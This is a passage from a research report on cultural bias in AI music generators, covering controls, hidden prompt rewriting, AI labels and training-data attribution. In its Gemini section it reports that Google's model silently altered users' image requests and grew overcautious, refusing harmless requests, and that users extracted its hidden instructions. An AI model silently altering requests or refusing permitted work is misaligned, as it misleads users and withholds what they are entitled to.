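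Some musicians doubt that genre is the right way to organise the controls. At a London workshop on small datasets that Bryan-Kinns and colleagues held in 2024, one group asked whether a person who models folk music wants to make folk music or metal. According to notes from the later analysis, sorting music by style may not be very useful, and musical features and context matter more. Separate controls for tuning, rhythm and instrument would suit such users better than a list of genres, but they would require more of the model, which would have to vary each feature independently.

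### Evidence on user control

The early experiments used small models that generated notes rather than audio. For *Novice-AI Music Co-Creation via AI-Steering Tools for Deep Generative Models* (2020), Louie, Coenen and colleagues asked 21 people with little or no experience of composing to write two short pieces, one with steering tools and one without. In both cases, participants used a network that fills in four-part harmony in the style of Bach. The tools let them generate one voice at a time, choose between alternatives, and move sliders from happy to sad or from conventional to surprising. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

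| Rating | Without steering tools | With steering tools |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 3.5 | 5.9 |
| Ownership of the piece | 3.8 | 5.2 |
| Ability to express creative goals | 3.8 | 5.5 |
| Trust in the AI's capability | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Uniqueness of the piece | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Effort | 4.8 | 4.1 |

The differences in uniqueness and effort were not statistically significant. Participants trusted the AI more and rated it as more capable when they had more controls, even though the underlying network was the same. A menu of ragas could likewise increase users' trust in a model that can't tell one raga from another.

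The happy–sad slider also relied on a Western convention, favouring major or minor chords, which doesn't suit music without chords. The program applied the slider by multiplying the model's probability for each note by a weight, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose the model gives the natural third a probability of 50%, the flattened third that Bhairavi needs 1%, and all other notes combined 49%. Giving the flattened third a weight of ten and leaving the others at one raises its probability to only 0.10/1.09, or about 9%. The model also chose from 46 fixed pitches, so no slider could produce a makam interval that needed a pitch between two of them.

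A second experiment tested listeners as well as users. In *Expressive Communication*, Louie, Engel and Huang (2021) had 26 people compose piano music to match a picture and three keywords. With one interface, they chose among complete 15-second phrases the model had generated at random. With the other, they built the phrase from three five-second pieces and could ask for features such as a faster tempo or a lower pitch. Both interfaces used the same model.

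Average ratings for control rose from 2.58 to 5.0, and ratings for ownership from 2.42 to 4.8. The gain in control was very large, at about 1.3 times the standard deviation of the participants' individual differences. Listeners, who compared each person's two pieces without using either interface, noticed much less difference. When judging which piece better matched the picture, they favored the steered one by an average of 0.31 on a scale from −2 to 2, where 1 would mean a weak preference. The paper also states that steered pieces sounded more musical, but the average it prints is negative, which on its scale would mean the opposite.

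Steering helped with requests for fear and conflict, which the model's random output rarely conveyed, but not with requests for sadness or curiosity. Controls might similarly help most with traditions that a model can produce but rarely does. They can't add music the model is unable to produce, since the steering interface only searched through phrases the model had already generated.

Later studies suggest that musicians also value control. Participants in *Exploring the Needs of Practising Musicians in Co-Creative AI Through Co-Design* (2025) wanted the final say over their work, including its "melody and chords". Students in *Exploring the Collaborative Co-Creation Process with AI* (2025) moved towards tools with more adjustable settings as they gained experience. In the UK–China project on marginalised music, Bryan-Kinns and Li concluded that interfaces should explain how a model works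 and give musicians more meaningful control over it. The London workshop's notes mention a "real lack of off the shelf tools for non-developers". These findings come from interviews and discussions, so there are no effect sizes.

A menu of traditions would fit how people already write prompts. In the 200 Udio prompts that Park and Arthur studied, about 95% named a genre, and genre terms made up 39% of the words. Listeners also recognized some of these genres in the music. They used the word "country" to describe 74% of the songs whose prompts contained it, but used "rock" for only 36% of the songs whose prompts contained that word. However, the listeners were students at an American university, who might not use the word "Gnawa" even for a perfect rendering, so this measure would not work for traditions they don't know.

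None of these studies asked experts in a non-Western tradition whether more control made the music more accurate. There is good evidence that controls increase people's sense of control, but none that they improve cultural accuracy.

### Hidden rewriting and Gemini's images of people

The best-known failure of automatic prompt rewriting was in image generation. In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini app from generating images of people, three weeks after launching the feature. Users had received pictures of multiracial Nazi soldiers and of medieval British kings with historically implausible ancestry. According to Ars Technica's *Google's hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024), Gemini appeared to add terms such as "South Asian" or "non-binary" to a request before passing it to the image model.

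Google did not confirm this. The evidence came from users who got Gemini to reveal its instructions, including Peter Gostev, whose findings appear in Maginative's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images*. Anchorage Daily News' *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024) reports that, for Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, possible causes included hidden additions and Google prioritizing images of people with darker skin when choosing which to display.

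In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), Google said it had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world, but had failed to allow for requests where a range would be wrong. It said the model had also become too cautious and refused harmless requests. In 2022, OpenAI had announced a narrower rule for its image generator, which applied only when a prompt, such as "firefighter", described a person without specifying race or gender.

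Even a narrower rule can work inconsistently. Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, tested OpenAI's DALL·E 3, which showed them its rewritten prompts. For "a group of rich people", it added the word "diverse", yet slightly fewer than half of the 20 images showed much variety in skin tone. For "rich people", it did not add the word. For "a successful person", the rewritten prompts mentioned neither ethnicity nor gender, and all 20 images showed someone who appeared to be a young white man. The image model's own defaults therefore persisted wherever the added text didn't specify otherwise.

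A music service could repeat Gemini's mistake by adding "with sitar" to random requests. More tracks would include Indian instruments, but a request for a Bach chorale would be misrepresented, and the sitar would become decoration in other tracks. The error would also be harder to notice than a wrongly depicted soldier, because many listeners would take the sitar for a production choice. There seems to be no published evidence that any music service adds regional terms like this. The Gemini case also doesn't show that all rewriting is harmful. A rewriter could turn "Indian classical music" into a request for a particular raga, tala and set of instruments, then let the user see and edit the new text. No one appears to have tested whether this improves accuracy.

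Casini and colleagues found hidden rewriting in 1,000 of the 20,519 Udio songs, where the service had replaced an artist's name with descriptive tags. One replacement for Taylor Swift had 14 tags, including "synthpop" and "nocturnal", while Bach became only "classical music, baroque music". The practice avoids imitating a named artist, but it could disadvantage traditions in which naming a master specifies a style precisely. If the replacement for a Hindustani singer were just "Indian classical", the user would lose the detail without knowing why.

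### What better controls cost

More choices can overwhelm a novice. Most people would not recognise any of the ragas on a menu of 200. The interface could show a few traditions first and list ragas, each with a recording, only after the user picks a tradition that uses them. The 2020 experiment found no significant increase in effort, but its participants had a 30-minute tutorial and far fewer options.

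Anyone who selects "Gnawa" from a menu will reasonably expect to hear Gnawa, so developers should test each entry with qualified musicians before listing it. Some traditions would then be visibly excluded from the menu, but this is more honest than listing styles the model can't produce well. Unclear labels can also mislead users. In the 2020 experiment, some participants moved the "surprising" slider hoping to get more or shorter notes, which it didn't reliably produce.

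Controls can also shift the work of correcting bias onto users. If a model renders pop acceptably in 80% of attempts and the raga Bhairavi in 20%, a pop user needs 1.25 attempts on average and a Bhairavi user needs five. On a service that charges per track, the Bhairavi user also pays four times as much. Someone who doesn't know the raga can't correct the output and may keep the first clip.

Many users will leave the defaults alone. In the 2020 experiment, nine of the 21 participants made their first request without changing a slider, even though they had just done the tutorial. People who publish songs may use the controls more. Only about a quarter of the Suno songs in the 2024 collection had a stored description for the system to turn into lyrics, which suggests that most of the others came from people who filled in the detailed fields themselves. But the collection leaves out songs that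 users didn't publish.

Personalised defaults could make cultural bias worse. In March 2026, Suno added My Taste, a feature that *Suno AI prompts that actually work in v5.5* (roo, 2026) describes as "automatic preference learning". If it affects vague prompts, someone who has always made pop may get more pop when they ask for "relaxing evening music" and never come across the alternatives.

### Testing the interface alone

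The 2021 experiment is a good template for a cultural test because it held the model fixed and had outsiders judge the music. Researchers could assign people at random to one of four interfaces for the same music model:

- a plain text box
- a text box with popular tags
- a menu of specific traditions, with a short explanation of each
- a menu that looks the same but has no effect on the prompt

The last would show how much of the sense of control comes from just having buttons, provided the researchers tell participants about it afterwards.

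Each participant would hear a real recording, without its name, and try to generate something in the same tradition in at most five attempts. Musicians who don't know which interface produced a clip would then identify its tradition and, where relevant, its mode. Participants would separately rate how much control they had and how confident they were in the result. In a second task, participants would request music without naming a tradition, such as music for a dinner, to show how each interface changes the mix of styles.

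The researchers should also have an expert write the best possible prompts for the same model. If 22% of the expert's clips are correct and 20% of the menu's are, a better interface would add little, and the developer should work on the training data instead. If 60% of the expert's clips are correct, a better interface could help a great deal.

The test would need about 135 participants per interface, or 540 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in correct clips from 20% to 35%. At 48 seconds per clip, one musician could judge all the participants' final choices in just over seven hours.

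## Labels that tell listeners and users what they hear

A label can warn listeners that a track may misrepresent the raga Bhairavi, but it does not change the music. Labels for generated music can make three different claims, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

| Label | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | "Made with AI" | A declaration, a watermark or a detector |
| Reliability | "Musicians recognised the requested raga in 65 of 100 test tracks" | Listening tests for each tradition |
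| Influence | "These recordings influenced this track" | Training-data attribution |

Streaming services and lawmakers have concentrated on labeling music's origin. Mehta and colleagues recommend making influences traceable and providing background information about a style.

### "Made with AI"

The simplest origin label relies on what the uploader discloses. In September 2025, Spotify announced that it would display AI credits in a format developed through DDEX, the music industry's metadata standards body. Labels and distributors supply the credits, which can show separately whether AI contributed to the vocals, the instruments or the post-production. A sarangi player who used AI only to generate a background drone can therefore credit AI for that part alone.

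Declarations fail when the uploader is dishonest. Han, Panahi and Tatar (2026), in *ARIA*, describe how the folk musician Murphy Campbell found AI covers of her performances on Spotify in January 2026. Someone had made them from her YouTube videos and uploaded them under her name, and the same songs kept reappearing despite weeks of reports.

A watermark is a signal that the generator hides in the audio for software to find later. It works only if the developer adds it and the signal survives compression and file conversion. A detector instead looks for traces that generators leave by accident, so it doesn't need the developer's cooperation. Deezer began labelling albums with AI-generated tracks in June 2025, using its own detector.

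Detection errors could heavily affect small traditions. Suppose a service has 1,000 human recordings and 100 generated tracks in one tradition, and its detector catches 99% of the generated tracks but also flags 1% of the human ones. It would correctly label 99 tracks as generated and wrongly label ten. If noisy field recordings raised the false alarm rate to 5%, about a third of all the labels would be on human recordings.

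Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generators to mark synthetic audio in a machine-readable form, though listeners may never see the mark. The requirement has applied since August 2, 2026, with extra time for generators already on the market. The Act also requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them, but a deepfake has to resemble something that exists, such as a real person or event. An invented sarangi solo that imitates no particular player may well fall outside that rule.

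All of these measures disclose that a machine made the music, but not whether it is culturally accurate, so a correct Bhairavi and a pop song with a sitar would get the same label.

Listeners need some help identifying the origin of music because they often can't tell by ear whether it came from a human or an AI. Chang and Jing (2026), in *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, played 18 melodies to 71 people with musical training and asked whether each came from a human, an AI or both together. Their answers for the AI melodies were close to random. Even for the human melodies, they were wrong 54.7% of the time, compared with 67% expected from guessing. The test was hard because the AI had learned from the same composer's songs.

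### How an AI label changes listeners' judgments

*Perception of AI-Generated Music* (Stammer, Strauss and Knees, December 2025) reports an experiment with 178 listeners and 76 tracks generated by Suno and Stable Audio. The researchers told one group that AI had composed the music and another that it came from film soundtracks. They told a third group that the tracks were a mixture of human and AI music and asked them to guess which was which. On a scale from 1 to 5, average liking was 2.88 in the AI group, 3.18 in the soundtrack group and 2.87 in the guessing group. The gap of 0.30 between the first two is about 0.6 standard deviations of the differences between songs.

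The AI group liked the music as much as the group that had to guess, so this may not be a penalty for AI. The word "soundtrack" may instead have raised the ratings by suggesting a professional film production.

When Stammer and colleagues accounted for differences between individual listeners, including their attitudes to AI, the gap shrank from 0.30 to 0.21. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.02 to 0.43, so the data are compatible with no effect and with one larger than the original. They conclude that attitudes to AI largely drove the original effect. Another reading is possible, because they assigned listeners to groups at random and measured attitudes after the music, when the label could already have influenced them. The choice of generator mattered more than the label, since listeners rated Suno's tracks 0.59 points higher than Stable Audio's.

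In *Is there a "mind" behind the music?*, Wu and Holmes (2026) played eight short piano pieces, four by human composers and four by an AI system, to 300 adults in the United States and labelled each piece "Human" or "AI" regardless of who had composed it. Participants imagined a story for 57% of the pieces labelled human and 50% of those labelled AI. Their average engagement with the story was 3.42 on a six-point scale under the human label and 3.23 under the AI label, a small effect of about 0.17 standard deviations. Who had actually composed the piece made no significant difference.

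Other results are mixed. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* (He and Sun, 2026) reviews 18 studies of listeners. In one, 120 people gave lower ratings to classical piano recordings when they believed an AI was playing. In another, 64 people heard AI-generated pop songs with randomly assigned labels. They reported more positive emotion for songs labelled AI, and most of their other ratings didn't differ between labels.

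Hardly any of this research involves non-Western music. Stammer and colleagues used 15 styles, ranging from swing to doom metal, and one of Wu and Holmes's pieces is *In the Mystic Land of Egypt*, by the English composer Albert Ketèlbey. He and Sun review a study of Japanese pop with 101 participants, but that study compared different songs instead of changing the label. The closest evidence on traditional music is an earlier study, cited by Stammer and colleagues, that found a bias against AI authorship among Irish folk musicians.

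No one appears to have tested an AI label on ragas or makams with listeners who know them. The existing experiments measure enjoyment and engagement, which have little to do with the purpose of a cultural label. They don't show whether a label stops someone from learning a wrong version of a raga.

### A label for reliability

A reliability label would report how often a model gets a tradition right, based on the raga-identification test proposed earlier. If musicians recognised Bhairavi in 65 of 100 tracks, the label would give 65% and its 95% confidence interval, 55% to 74%. With the same success rate on only 20 tracks, the interval would be 43% to 82%, which is too wide to be much use.

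At 48 seconds per track and $30 an hour, testing 200 ragas with 100 tracks each would take one musician about 267 hours and cost $8,000. The developer would need several musicians and have to repeat the test for each new version of the model.

The figure describes the model as a whole, so at 65%, about 35 of every 100 users who ask for Bhairavi would get a wrong version with the same label as the correct ones. An automatic recogniser could check each clip, but it would make errors too, and many networks are weakest on the traditions where the check matters most. The label should also state what the musicians judged, because a clip can be recognisable as Bhairavi and still have clumsy ornaments or lose the tala.

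A label shown only in the interface is lost when a user downloads a track and posts it elsewhere. Listeners there will see the label only if the file's metadata contains the information and the new service displays it.

### "These recordings influenced the output"

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training recording contributed to a generated track. Measuring this directly would mean retraining the model without each recording in turn and seeing how the output changes. That would take far too much computation, so researchers use approximations.

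Choi, Koo and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning*, work backwards from the output. They first adjust the model so that it "unlearns" the generated track, while protecting the weights that matter most for the rest of its training. Then they measure the model's error on every training recording again. The score of recording *i* is

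score = *L*<sub>after</sub>(*i*) − *L*<sub>before</sub>(*i*)

where *L* is the model's error on that recording. If unlearning a generated sarangi solo raises the error on one old recording from 0.40 to 0.43 and leaves the others unchanged, that recording gets the credit.

Researchers at Sony AI tested this on a model trained on 115,000 tracks, or 4,356 hours of music. As a check, they unlearned 40 of the training tracks, each of which should come first in its own ranking. With the best settings, all 40 did. In an earlier version that didn't exclude the silence added to short files, the average rank was about 6,600. Generated tracks had no correct answer to compare with, but across 16 of them, the unlearning scores correlated only 0.11 to 0.56 with those from four other methods.

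Attributing one generated track took 20 minutes on one H100 graphics processor and then about five hours on eight, or about 40 GPU hours. Complete Music Update's *Sony boffins say new tech can reveal what music went into the* (2026) puts this at about 250 dollars per track. Most of the computing time grows with the size of the training collection. The 382,000 hours of music listed in Suno's leaked code are 88 times as much as in this test, so attributing one track would take about 3,500 GPU hours and cost 22,000 dollars. A service could attribute a small sample of its output to divide up royalties, but it couldn't show every user a list of influences this way.

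Attribution methods can also be inaccurate. In *ARIA*, Han and colleagues compared four of them with the results of actually retraining a piano model. The best had a correlation of 0.318 with those results, and the worst 0.089. On an audio model, some methods ranked the training recordings in almost the same order whatever the output.

Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, measured this by splitting every score into three parts:

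score = global part + group part + specific part

The global part is a recording's average score over all outputs. The group part is the average of what remains within a cluster of outputs that draw on similar recordings, and the specific part is what is left for a single output. For one model and method, the global part made up 65% of the variation in the scores. Royalties based on those scores would go largely to the same recordings whether the user had asked for a raga or a rock ballad. With other methods the global part was as low as 1% to 4%, so who gets paid could depend on the method chosen.

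Subtracting errors may also favour noisy recordings. Suppose unlearning raises the error on a field recording from 0.80 to 0.84 and on a studio track from 0.10 to 0.13. The field recording gets the higher score, although its error rose by 5% and the studio track's by 30%. Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, divide the difference by the sum of the two errors. The field recording then scores 0.02 and the studio track 0.13. Their method clearly outperformed earlier ones, but they tested it only on images. They consider existing attribution methods too unreliable for real-world use.

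### Why credit to a tradition is harder

A cheaper attribution method compares the sound of the output with the training recordings, without examining the model's internals. To test this, Yu and Liu (2026), in *TrueMuse*, fine-tuned three music models on small sets of clips, so that they knew which recordings each model had just learned from. A program then searched for those clips among 228,000 unrelated ones. The table shows the share of source clips that appeared in its top ten results.

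| What the clips had in common | Share found |
|---|---|
| An instrument | 46.5% |
| A musician | 30.5% |
| A melody (one clip) | 23.9% |
| A genre | 10.1% |

An instrument has a distinctive sound that a network can match, while a genre is a pattern across many different recordings. With six clips per genre instead of three, the share fell to 4.1%. The genres were the eight most common in a large archive, and the networks would probably do worse on a tradition that was rare in their training data. But the test is strict for genres, because it counts a very similar jazz recording as a mistake if it wasn't one of the chosen clips.

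Adding up the scores of individual tracks doesn't solve the problem either. If a model learned the same Bhairavi phrase from ten recordings, removing any one would change little while the other nine remain. Each recording would score near zero, and so would the tradition, even though the phrase would disappear if all ten were removed. Serrà and colleagues found a strong case of this effect when they retrained an image model without a random 40% of its data and it still produced strikingly similar pictures.

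A better test would be to remove a whole tradition from the training data, retrain the model and measure how much less likely it becomes to produce the output. Han, Liu and colleagues did something similar with clusters of influential clips, deleting 3,000 of 30,000 at a time. Their retraining took 830 GPU hours, which was feasible because they only fine-tuned existing models on 83 hours of music. A commercial developer would have to train its model from scratch once for each tradition, but each retrained model could then help assess any number of outputs.

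The model's groupings may not match any tradition that people recognize. When Han, Liu and colleagues clustered 480 generated tracks by the recordings that influenced them, two tracks in the same cluster had the same genre at most 20% of the time, compared with 8% by chance. The choice of grouping also affects which recordings get the most credit. With three of the methods, about half of the 50 recordings with the highest specific scores changed when the researchers grouped the outputs by these clusters instead of by genre.

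Explanations of an influence can have a Western bias too. *ARIA* reports whether the influence lies in rhythm, harmony or timbre, but for audio it leaves out melody, which is central to a raga, because software can't yet extract melody reliably from a full recording. The harmony measure also relies partly on the twelve pitch classes of Western music, so it could miss makam intervals.

### False authority and protection for students

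A list of famous Hindustani singers under a generated clip would make it look authentic, even if the model had learned only their vocal timbre and got the raga wrong. A reliability figure might reassure listeners in the same way, because few would ask what the musicians had tested. If a service labels most AI tracks but misses some, listeners may take a missing label as proof that a human performed the music.

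Labels could also hurt musicians from the tradition. A singer who uses AI to clean up an old recording might have to use the same label as someone who generated a song from a prompt. If the bias among Irish folk musicians is typical of traditions that prize authenticity, the label would hurt that singer more than it would a pop producer. Credits that specify what the AI did reduce this problem, but only if listeners read them.

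Labels would most help listeners who can't recognise a model's errors themselves. A trained musician can hear when a clip of Bhairavi uses the wrong third, but a beginner looking for examples to imitate can't, and may practise the mistake for weeks. Mehta and colleagues warn that teachers, too, may unknowingly treat generated music as authentic and pass on its errors. An origin label would at least give them a reason to check the clip against a known performer. Machine-readable marks would also let archives and developers keep generated tracks out of their collections, so that new models don't learn the mistakes of earlier ones.

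Researchers could easily test whether labels protect students. They could play beginners a mix of correct and incorrect clips of a raga, with no label, an origin label or a reliability label, and ask them a day later which of two phrases belongs to the raga. A useful label would reduce the errors beginners learn from the incorrect clips without making them distrust the correct ones. Afterwards, the researchers should correct any mistakes the beginners have learned.

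Until better evidence exists, a cautious label could show both the track's origin and how reliably the model produces the requested style: "AI-generated. Requested style: raga Bhairavi. Musicians recognised this raga in 65 of 100 test tracks. No musician has checked this one."
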